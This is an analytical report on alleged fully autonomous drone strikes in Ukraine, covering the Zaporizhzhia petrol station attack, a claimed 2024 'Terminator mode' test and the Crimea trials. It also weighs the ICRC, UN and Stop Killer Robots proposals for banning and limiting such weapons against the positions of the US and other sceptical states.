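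On 25 August, soon after the New York Times' story appeared, AFP reported that, according to experts, there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons "to directly target humans". The strike doesn't contradict this, since a weapon that searches for gas tanks can kill whoever is standing near one. In the same article, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, said that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield and in broader environments, which raised the risk to civilians.

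The distinction would be little comfort to the families, and it does not excuse the crew. Whether or not the attack was lawful, whoever sent half a dozen armed drones to a petrol station in a large city could expect people to be there, and the software played its part in the decision only after they had sent the drones.

### Where the computers come from

Nvidia says it does not sell the Jetson Orin in Russia. It told Gizmodo that students, developers and startups buy the modules, that it cannot track them after a sale, and that it would take "appropriate action" against customers who violate US export controls. The circuit board that carried the chip had a "Made in China" stamp, according to Gizmodo.

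On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contains the same module as the Molniya. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026) treats this as a strong sign that the missile uses AI. That conclusion may be premature, because the module can also do simpler jobs. According to The Insider, the module's markings date it to March 2025, three years after Western governments imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia.

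TechSpot reported in 2025 that smugglers relabel such hardware as consumer gadgets and send it in small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. US investigators estimated that about $17 million worth of Nvidia products reached Russia this way in 2023. At a few hundred dollars a module, a tenth of that sum would buy modules for several thousand drones. Ukraine says about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

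Export controls can make the modules more expensive and slower to get, but are unlikely to keep them out of Russian drones altogether, because each drone needs only one and any hobbyist can legally buy the same modules elsewhere.

### Earlier claims from Libya and Ukraine

The best-known earlier case comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts monitoring the arms embargo for the Security Council described fighting in 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons had hunted down the troops' convoys, and it named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

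The panel did not say that this was the first killing by an autonomous weapon, although many news reports did. It identified nobody killed by a Kargu-2 and did not establish that one had chosen its own target in a particular attack. It wrote that the convoys had been "remotely engaged", which could suggest a pilot. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the panel had published nothing about the software that could disprove it.

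The UN panel is a better source than the Ukrainian investigators because it belonged to neither side in the war, but its evidence is much thinner. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia includes a date, an address, three names and the contents of a computer's memory, though outsiders have not seen all of it.

Similar claims about the V2U, the Russian drone that Beskrestnov linked to the petrol stations in Kharkiv, date back to 2025. OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025) summarised a Ukrainian intelligence report that Russia was using the drone in the north-eastern Sumy region and that it searched for and selected targets itself. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reported that it ran image recognition on a Jetson Orin. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*,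 a Ukrainian corps that shot down a V2U near Pokrovsk, in the Donetsk region, described similar abilities.

All of this information comes from Ukraine and concerns what the drone can do. CSIS judged that the V2U came close to full autonomy but did not reach it. Beskrestnov considers the V2U the forerunner of the new Molniya. He told Radio NV that the two systems looked very similar and that the Russians had probably succeeded in training a neural network after trying for several years.

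OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, another machine-written entry, makes the far more serious allegation that the V2U has attacked groups of people, including at markets. The entry draws on Ukrainian news stories from September 2025, several of which quote Beskrestnov.

The most serious of these claims has the weakest evidence. If the software was looking for people, this attack would be worse than the one in Zaporizhzhia, and it would be what experts told AFP nobody had confirmed. But the entry gives no date, town or number of victims, and a witness at a market can't tell what a drone was looking for. An attack on a van parked between the stalls would look much the same as one on the shoppers.

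### Which use was first

If landmines count as autonomous weapons, such weapons have been killing people for well over a century. Anyone who calls a drone strike "the first" therefore has to specify what it was the first example of.

According to Tom's Hardware, Bondar called Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her qualifications allow for earlier cases without evidence, such as the alleged market attacks, and for earlier deaths of soldiers or deaths caused by other armies' drones. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) kept only some of these qualifications, writing that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted "without a human in the loop".

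A Ukrainian drone developer says that drones found and killed Russian soldiers by themselves in a 2024 test. Wilkins, in *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers*, called this the "first confirmed death" from a fully autonomous robot weapon, although the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) more cautiously says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat, but this overlooks the reports about Libya five years earlier. If the developer is right, Ukraine killed soldiers this way about two years before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, using drones that, unlike the Molniya, were meant to find people.

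## Ukraine's tests of autonomous drones

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and technology supplier, says that Ukrainian drones killed soldiers by themselves in 2024. He described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, and New Scientist published his account on 10 June 2026 in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ukraine's official position is that a human makes the decision to use a weapon. Kokhanovskyy's account contradicts this for at least one mission, and a former defence minister's description of trials in Crimea is also hard to reconcile with the official position.

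### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Kokhanovskyy says Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in the Donetsk region. Small Wars Journal dates the test to around mid-2024. In "Terminator mode", the drones cut their radio link, looked for targets with onboard software and attacked without human input. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). If his account is accurate, the software chose its own targets within an area that people had selected. That would make the test a clearer case of an autonomous weapon than the strike in Zaporizhzhia, where the crew had picked the petrol station.

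The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attacks. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found what Kokhanovskyy called "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He inferred that the ten drones had hit them. His inference is reasonable if the pilots knew what the area had looked like shortly before, but the reports mention no earlier pictures. Fighting was heavy around Chasiv Yar that summer, and artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the same men. If each hit took one drone, the other seven are unaccounted for and either crashed, found nothing or struck something the pilots overlooked.

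The test's date is another reason for some doubt. A year later, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. But a crude version of Terminator mode could have worked in 2024, because software allowed to attack anything it detects doesn't need to be good at telling objects apart.

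Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the story that drones found and killed the enemy unaided, because it is good advertising for his own drones. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy, according to Small Wars Journal, and he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a human only at the last step.

On the other hand, he was describing what may have been an unlawful attack, which would be an odd thing to invent at an embassy event. *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), a booklet by the humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, explains that drone operators and their commanders can be personally liable for unlawful attacks under international treaties and Ukraine's criminal code. According to Small Wars Journal, Kyiv is unlikely ever to confirm the test.

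A test like this probably took place, but it is less certain that the drones killed anyone. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls Kokhanovskyy's statements the only evidence that soldiers have died this way. The evidence may never improve much, because a drone with no link to an operator leaves no operator's log or video feed.

By all accounts the army ran the test only once. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown drones to be more effective with a human involved. That is possible, but the army could also have stopped for legal reasons, or continued testing without telling Kokhanovskyy.

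### The trials in Crimea

The second claim comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026. According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times article on Zaporizhzhia, he said that in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, Ukraine's armed forces were testing AI systems that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks. Türk probably meant these tests when he spoke in September of Ukrainian field tests, because he seems to have relied on the same article for the Russian strike.

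Fedorov is a better source than Kokhanovskyy because he had run the ministry and was talking about a current programme of the armed forces. He is not neutral, though. Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, describes him as an advocate of drone and robot warfare who expected the strategy to outlast his dismissal.

The summary omits almost all the details needed for a legal assessment, including the type of drone, the number of flights and what the software was looking for. Ukrainian firms have been developing long-range drones that use computer vision to identify oil tanks and air-defence radars, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), which summarises an earlier New York Times report. Crimea has many of both. Searching for radars would be fairly close to the established uses of autonomous weapons, but searching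 for fuel tanks would raise the same problems as the Russian attack on the petrol station.

The absence of reported deaths is only slightly reassuring, because Russia controls what journalists can see in Crimea.

*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says that Hornet drones hit supply routes around Mariupol in June "without human intervention". But it also says that Ukraine had programmed them to lock on to targets, which could mean ordinary final-stage guidance, so the column isn't strong evidence of another autonomous weapon.

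### Guidance after the pilot lets go

Most of the AI that Ukraine uses in attacks is for guiding drones in the final stage of flight. The best-known example is the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company, Swift Beat. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian startup, sells guidance modules for cheap drones. According to Newser's summary, the new weapons are still brittle and often less precise than a skilled pilot.

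In October the news site LB.ua, citing soldiers of the Khartiia brigade, reported that the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot. This may only mean that the drone can finish an attack after losing its link to the pilot. Some developers told the New York Times that their systems could already attack soldiers without human input, but this does not prove that the systems have been used that way.

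In September the ministry and Brave1, a government-backed programme for defence technology, tested guidance modules from seven manufacturers. According to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), this was the first test of the technology on such a scale under a single scenario. Holovne v Ukraini reports that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven manufacturers passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

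The test is fairly lenient, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing. Six passes out of seven is about what to expect from drones that hit three times in four, which fits CSIS's earlier estimate of 70 to 80 percent. The published scenario has one vehicle to find and mentions no civilian traffic, so the test measured whether a drone could follow a truck but gave little evidence of whether the software would have picked the right one.

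Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the starting number. The armed forces now use more than 70 models of AI and machine-vision systems to hit targets. These figures show that software commonly steers the last part of an attack, but not how often it picks the target.

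### What the ministry's rule forbids

Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. This description is probably wrong, because such a rule would ban the Bumblebee and the products the ministry was considering buying in September.

Other accounts describe a narrower rule. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, writes that the ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify the target in the final stages of interception. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage. These are all paraphrases, and the ministry does not appear to have published the rule.

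UNITED24 Media's version is the most plausible because it fits what the ministry does in public. Under that version, software may steer the drone, but a human has to choose or confirm the target. It would allow the Bumblebee and the September trial when a pilot confirms the target, but not Terminator mode. The word "interception" leaves some doubt because it usually refers to shooting down aircraft or drones, and a rule written for interceptor drones might not cover attacks on trucks and trenches.

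The Crimea trials are harder to explain. If the software selects targets independently, it is unclear what a human verifies. The ministry may exempt tests from the rule, or an officer may approve each target before the drone attacks, in which case Fedorov overstated the software's independence. The trials may also have broken the rule, but a former minister probably would not have volunteered that.

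UNITED24 Media also says in the same article that Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ban is only an internal ministry rule. But then the ministry could change the rule without public debate, and outsiders might not notice.

Officials at the June press event said that the government was already discussing looser rules with defence companies. No change appears to have been announced between July and early December, although Fedorov lost his post then. In September, the ministry held that AI guidance needed to be scaled up and that a human still decided on the use of weapons. Ukrainian soldiers also said in October that humans made the decision to attack, according to Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026).

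That decision means less when the pilot cannot see the target. Radio Svoboda quoted an enthusiastic description of the technology in October, according to which the software can spot a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it, and mark it with a small square. A pilot who approves a marked target without seeing it follows the rule but relies mostly on the software to identify the target correctly.

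Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. His claim seems too sweeping for a pilot who has a clear picture and time to break off an attack, but it applies well to one who approves a square without checking it.

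### Ukraine's case for more autonomy

Ukraine's first argument is that its drones have to work under jamming. CSIS found that autonomous navigation made strikes three to four times more likely to succeed. Target recognition range had increased from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. These gains don't require the software to choose the target, and the technology may not be ready for that. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and constant communication") reported in September 2026 that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

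The second argument is that having robots and drones do the fighting wherever possible is, in Fedorov's words, "how we save the lives of our soldiers." NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, which quotes him, also reports that drones account for about 95 percent of Russian losses along the front line. Kramer describes two soldiers in a Kyiv coffee shop who asked for a picture with the dismissed minister and gave a thumbs-up.

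Soldiers reasonably want to stay out of the trenches, and remotely piloted drones allow this without removing human decisions, because a pilot can choose the target from far behind the front. The shortage of personnel is therefore a better argument for autonomy than the danger to soldiers. Sine Engineering's Pasika system lets one operator manage dozens of drones, which reduces the number of operators needed while formally keeping a human in control. If many of those drones find targets at once, though, the operator will have very little time for each.

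Ukraine's third argument is that Russia is doing the same. The New York Times reported in *Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) that in March the ministry offered Ukrainian and allied companies millions of drone videos to train AI models, saying it had to improve AI targeting to compete with Russia. In November the Ukrainian research group Molfar and the technology site AIN published *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), which traces Russian work on automated guidance to at least 2022. It describes a researcher at a Moscow institute whose name later appeared on patents for recognising military vehicles, and a drone maker who told Russia's defence ministry in 2023 about talks on a guidance system.

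Russia's programme is real and began early. But if Kokhanovskyy's test happened as he says, it came before the first public reports of the V2U in 2025, so Ukraine was not simply copying a weapon Russia had already used. Russia could make the same argument by pointing to Terminator mode.

Hoskins is critical but has some sympathy for Ukraine. He said that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that international law will always clash with that to some extent. His argument predicts government behaviour well, but it fails as a legal defence because states wrote the law of armed conflict for wars, including wars of survival.

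### The wounded, the surrendering and civilians

A drone ordered to attack everything in an area would also attack people the law protects, including soldiers who are surrendering. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut, Ruslan Anitin, signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. The pilots saw his gestures on the video, dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines. If the drones in the 2024 test worked as Kokhanovskyy said, they would have killed a soldier in Anitin's position.

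The same applies to a man too badly wounded to fight, or to a medic treating him. A few hundred civilians still lived in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. The reports do not say whether the search area included any homes, or whether anyone checked for them.

Better software would solve only part of this. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War*, by a writer who has spent time with Ukrainian drone units, reports that autonomous targeting systems struggle to distinguish combatants from noncombatants, and that troops have started wearing civilian clothes to evade drones. Software trained to attack only people in uniform will miss those soldiers, but training it to find them anyway will put civilians at risk.

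Like autonomous drones, artillery crews who shell a trench do not see a white flag. That comparison could justify some autonomous attacks on a position the army has just watched for hours. But a drone that searches for targets may follow a wounded man who has crawled away from the trench. The ICRC worries about this loosening of limits on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them.

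Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone troops, warned in September of the risk of losing control over military AI, according to 24 Kanal.

Assigning blame afterwards would also be difficult. According to Geneva Call's booklet, operators may answer for unlawful attacks they carry out, and commanders for unlawful orders they give or abuses they should have known about. This is easy to apply to a commander who sends drones to kill everything in an area, but harder to apply to one who ordered an attack on trucks and had test results showing that the software recognised trucks, but whose drones hit an ambulance.

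## The ban and limits proposed by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross

Guterres and the ICRC's president, Spoljaric, made the most prominent of the calls that Türk joined in September. They want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and limit how armies use all others. Under such a treaty, an army could not send out drones in Terminator mode or a drone that looks for propane tanks at a petrol station.

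### The appeals of 2023 and 2026

In their October 2023 *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, Guterres and Spoljaric asked states to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons and to finish by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross". They said the treaty should ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and limit where, when and for how long armies use the rest, what they attack and how much force they use. They also worried that weapons which seem to spare soldiers and civilians could make governments more willing to go to war.

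States had still not begun to negotiate when Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal on 25 August 2026. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Without setting a new deadline, they urged states to start negotiations and named the November Review Conference as the "clearest path available". Mélanie Régimbal of the UN's disarmament office told reporters that this was unlikely to happen overnight, according to UN Geneva (2026).

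The new appeal omits much of the detail in the 2023 appeal. It has no list of limits and does not mention machine learning, which the first appeal called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". It also leaves out the sentence that Türk's wording resembled, about machines with the "power and discretion" to take lives.

Guterres and Spoljaric did not explain the cuts, but the most likely reason is that states had no common draft in 2023, so an appeal for a treaty had to describe what the treaty should contain. By August 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had a long draft, and the two mainly wanted states to negotiate on it. They added a warning that accountability would become "increasingly elusive", whereas in 2023 they had written only that states and individuals remain accountable.

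The ICRC first raised concerns about these weapons in 2011 and asked for international limits in 2015, but for years it took no position on whether the limits had to be legally binding. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) called for binding rules and proposed the two bans. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that this was "potentially game-changing" because the ICRC's position had greatly influenced the earlier bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

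### Weapons with unpredictable effects

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Because the ban covers use as well as design, the same weapon could be legal in one place and illegal in another. For example, a drone that reliably recognises tanks on an empty plain may be unpredictable in a town full of excavators and tractors.

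A swarm of drones that keeps learning during the attack is the clearest example. If an army sends twenty of them to find armoured vehicles, and the software changes its criteria for identifying them during the flight, the drones may end up attacking things that nobody tested them on. A treaty would explicitly ban such a weapon, though the ICRC thinks it would probably be illegal already, because existing law forbids weapons that an army cannot direct at a specific military target.

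More commonly, a drone's software learns to recognise targets before the flight and then no longer changes. Developers train it on thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts millions of internal numbers until it labels them correctly. Nobody writes down a rule such as "a tank has tracks and a turret" that could be checked for mistakes. Tests show how often the software is right about pictures like those in the test, but targets at the front can look different because of smoke, snow, netting over vehicles and the enemy's attempts to fool the camera. The commander therefore can't be sure what else might trigger an attack, and so can't judge beforehand whether the attack will be lawful.

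The 2023 appeal overstated this argument, since software that stops learning before launch does not write itself. Another good objection is that armies can predict a weapon's behavior well enough without being able to explain it. Gunners cannot say where a particular shell will land, but they know how widely their shells scatter. Software with a known error rate might be no worse than shells, and it might make fewer mistakes than a tired pilot watching a delayed video.

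However, shells scatter around a point the gunner has chosen, while a recognition error can send a drone to a school bus at the far end of the search area. An error rate from a test range also does not reliably predict the error rate on a battlefield that looks different. As for the tired pilot, the ICRC argues that we should compare people who use weapons against targets they have chosen with people who use weapons against targets they have not, rather than comparing humans with machines. The second group knows less about its own attacks, so the ICRC concludes that autonomy makes it harder to obey the law. The ICRC is right that these commanders know less, but it gives no figures to show which kind of attack kills more civilians.

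The scope of the ban depends largely on how states interpret the word "sufficiently". In 2021 one expert told Defense One that states would end up arguing about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon". The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among the likely examples. A strict reading would ban almost every drone that finds its targets with trained software, even one that attacks only tanks, while a loose reading would add little to the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC asks that users be able to predict the effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", and that they understand the sensors, the target profile and the risk of error. That is a sensible standard, but negotiators would still have to decide how much testing it takes to meet it.

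### Weapons that target people

For the second ban, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty text that would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This phrase nearly matches the 1997 treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. A second clause adds weapons whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". This seems to close a loophole, because an army could otherwise say that its drone was searching only for rifles, even though people would be carrying nearly all the rifles it found.

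Some border posts and military bases have remote-controlled sentry guns that pick out human targets by themselves, but a person must still authorise each shot. According to the ICRC, manufacturers have already offered versions that fire without this step, and the change may take no more than a software update or a new order. The ban would not cover guns that need a person's authorisation for each shot, but it would outlaw the versions that fire without it, as well as Terminator mode.

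The legal argument for this ban starts from the difficulty of recognising soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC notes that even the white flag means different things to different countries. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle also moves much like one about to shoulder it, and a sensor may not be able to tell them apart. If an army used such weapons in large numbers, they could keep striking people already out of the fight. This could break the old rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting so that nobody survives.

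The ICRC also worries that police forces might adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might get hold of them.

The moral argument is that a person should make any decision to kill, because a person can see the target as a human being and can hold fire even when the law allows the shot. This applies even if the software makes no mistakes. An autonomous weapon has only readings of heat, shape or movement, and it attacks if they match a profile, without anyone having considered the individual who dies. The ICRC calls this "death by algorithm". An ICRC expert said that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* reported.

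When landmines are cited as a precedent for autonomous weapons, the ICRC replies that most states decided mines were not tolerable. Armies have used mines for generations, and mines also kill without anybody considering the victim, whereas a drone could at least check for a uniform. States first tried to make mines safer, agreeing in 1996 on fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active. A year later, most of them concluded that this was not enough and banned mines that people set off. They left anti-vehicle mines legal, and the ICRC wants to draw much the same line for autonomous weapons.

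This is a good answer, but it supports the legal argument more than the moral one. States banned anti-personnel mines mainly because they killed soldiers and children indiscriminately, often years after the war. A drone that could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians would avoid that criticism but still violate human dignity. It is hard to settle whether that should count, since a soldier is arguably no better off if the person who shoots him looks at him first. The problem of surrender is the stronger reason for the ban because it should also trouble people who are not persuaded by the dignity argument.

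In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except mines, and it argued that a ban works best before armies have the weapon. If Kokhanovskyy's account of Chasiv Yar is true, Ukraine used such a weapon against people in 2024. But one test doesn't mean that armies rely on the weapon, and it would still be much easier to give up now than in ten years.

### Limits on all other autonomous weapons

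A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover a drone aimed at a fuel tank with people standing beside it. This is a serious objection because Ukrainian investigators say something similar happened in Zaporizhzhia. The second half of the ICRC's proposal is meant to address it by limiting the use of weapons that the treaty would leave legal.

The most important limit the ICRC proposes is that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Under existing law, an object can also become a military objective through its location, purpose or use. A hill may become one because of its location, a bridge because enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel while soldiers are staying there.

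The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. An army may attack the bus only while it is carrying soldiers, but the bus looks the same afterwards. A pilot who has watched the soldiers get on can tell when the bus is a lawful target, whereas a drone that identifies buses from a stored picture can't. Tanks are rarely put to civilian use, so a commander who sends a drone to look for tanks can be much more confident that whatever it finds will still be a lawful target.

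A propane tank at a petrol station is not a military objective by nature, even if an army sometimes refuels there. The limit on targets would therefore prohibit the attack in Zaporizhzhia as the investigators describe it, and no one would have to prove that the drone was looking for people. It would also prohibit Ukrainian drones that search for oil tanks on their own, but not those that search for air-defence radars.

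This rule would restrict armies a lot, since they also want to hit lorries, depots and bridges. They could still do so with a drone if a person chose the target, and final-stage guidance would remain legal. The rule would restrict them most where jamming covers too wide an area for a pilot to find the target first. The Geneva draft still contained the rule in December 2025, but it was gone by July 2026. In August, the ICRC asked states to restore it and to add the ban on targeting people, which the draft also lacked.

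The remaining limits are easiest to follow with a drone that hunts for the signals of air-defence radars:

- **Duration and area:** the crew might let it search for an hour over one stretch of the front, because the longer and wider the search, the more can change after launch.
- **Scale:** the crew would fix in advance how many strikes the weapon may carry out.
- **Situation:** it could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which would exclude a radar on the roof of an apartment block.
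- **Supervision:** as far as feasible, someone must be able to watch the drone, step in and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the drone must be able to destroy or disable itself.

The last of these allows for jamming, since a drone that has lost its link may continue if it can disable itself. The limit on situations makes no such allowance and is probably the hardest for an army to accept, because much of the war in Ukraine takes place in and around towns. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents the ban and limits together as a way to stop the least acceptable weapons without banning the rest.

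The proposed bans and limits would still allow a drone to search for tanks and kill the people inside, though nobody has considered them individually either. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers them most acute when the weapon targets people directly. Anyone who fully accepts the argument from dignity will find this compromise hard to defend. It is easier to justify legally, because a tank is a lawful target while its crew is fighting in it, and a crew that wants to surrender can usually climb out and walk away.

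### Who answers when nobody chose the victim

Criminal courts usually ask what the accused knew or intended. When a pilot steers a drone into an ambulance, the pilot chose that vehicle, and there is often a video of what the pilot could see. When software chooses the ambulance, no court can try the software, and the commander, the operator who only launched the drone, and the developers who may have finished their work years before can all truthfully deny having chosen it.

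The ICRC itself insists that a human always makes the decision to attack and that commanders remain accountable for it. On this view, there is no gap in accountability. An officer who releases a drone over a village is responsible for what it does there, just as an officer who orders a careless bombardment is responsible for what the shells do.

That is largely right as a matter of law, and the argument about accountability is better understood as one about evidence. An investigator who cannot reconstruct the software's choice will struggle to show that the commander should have foreseen it. Guterres and Spoljaric made the modest claim that responsibility becomes "harder to establish". Pilots can also plead honest mistakes, but an investigator can at least question them about what they saw.

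Clear limits would make investigations easier. It is much easier to prove that a drone searched a town for six hours with nobody watching than to prove how a commander expected its software to treat an ambulance. Under the ICRC's proposed rules, the unsupervised search alone would be a breach. It would not automatically make the commander a war criminal, because a state can violate a treaty without any individual committing a crime. To make such a breach a crime, states would also have to write the rules into their own criminal law.

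### How Stop Killer Robots compares

Stop Killer Robots went public in 2013 and has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch is one of its founders. Much like the ICRC, the campaign asks in *Our policies* for two bans and for rules on all other autonomous weapons.

The campaign's first ban depends on whether the user has "meaningful human control", rather than on whether the user can predict the weapon's effects, as the ICRC's does. The campaign would ban a weapon if nobody can limit where or how long it operates, or if its type of target can change during the mission without human approval. The learning swarm would be banned under both proposals. A simple drone that reliably recognises tanks but keeps searching until its battery dies might be predictable enough to fall outside the ICRC's ban but still fall under the campaign's. The ICRC's limits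 on duration and area would probably forbid it as well.

The campaign and the ICRC both want to ban weapons that target people, but they give the reasons different weight. The campaign objects above all that such weapons turn people into objects, so it would ban them "even when used with human control". The ICRC relies more on the risk to civilians and to soldiers who have stopped fighting. If developers one day produced software that recognised surrender reliably, the ICRC's legal argument would be weaker, but the campaign's objection would be unaffected.

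The campaign has no equivalent of the ICRC's rule that targets must be military objectives by nature. It wants users to understand the weapon and the place where they use it, which leaves more to the commander's judgement. The ICRC's rule is clearer when applied to the drone in Zaporizhzhia.

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots differ more on tactics. The ICRC called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations and wants states to add a protocol to the CCW, with talks in 2027. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also supports negotiations on that draft, but the campaign worries that the talks focus so much on complying with existing law that states are losing sight of human control. It thinks one year of negotiations would be enough and cares little about which forum hosts them. It had already written in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025)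 that CCW parties were unlikely to agree on a mandate by consensus.

The campaign therefore points to Article 8 of the convention as a way around a single objection. Any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the others for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128 parties, the UN must convene a conference open to every state. Stop Killer Robots counts 66 CCW parties that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva draft. That is one more than Article 8 requires, but some of those governments may negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part.

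## The case against a binding treaty

The United States and Russia both argue that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, which would make a treaty unnecessary. Beyond that, the sceptical states want different things. The United States accepts voluntary written norms, while Russia thinks each state should decide for itself how to keep humans responsible. Turkey joined the September consensus after stating on the record that it should not lead to a treaty. China says it wants a treaty, but a treaty using its definition would ban very few weapons.

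### The United States

In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then a US under secretary of state, presented a list of voluntary measures at a conference in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) described the American approach as self-restraint instead of new treaties. The list became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. These states promise, among other things, to test such systems, train their users and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways, but the declaration bans nothing and is not enforced.

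The United States accepts that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited. In 2025 it joined ten allies, including Britain, Japan and Poland, in submitting draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures", which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. But the eleven countries based the articles on existing humanitarian law, so the prohibitions would mostly have spelled out what that law already forbids.

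In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In September a senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the US position had hardened over the previous six months.

The Americans also object to the word "control". At the Geneva session in March they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy. The difference matters after an attack has gone wrong, because an investigator can often find out whether anyone was able to stop a drone, but it is much harder to prove that a commander acted in bad faith.

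### The Pentagon's own rules

US policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires realistic testing, a legal review, and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, although the deputy secretary can waive this approval in an urgent case.

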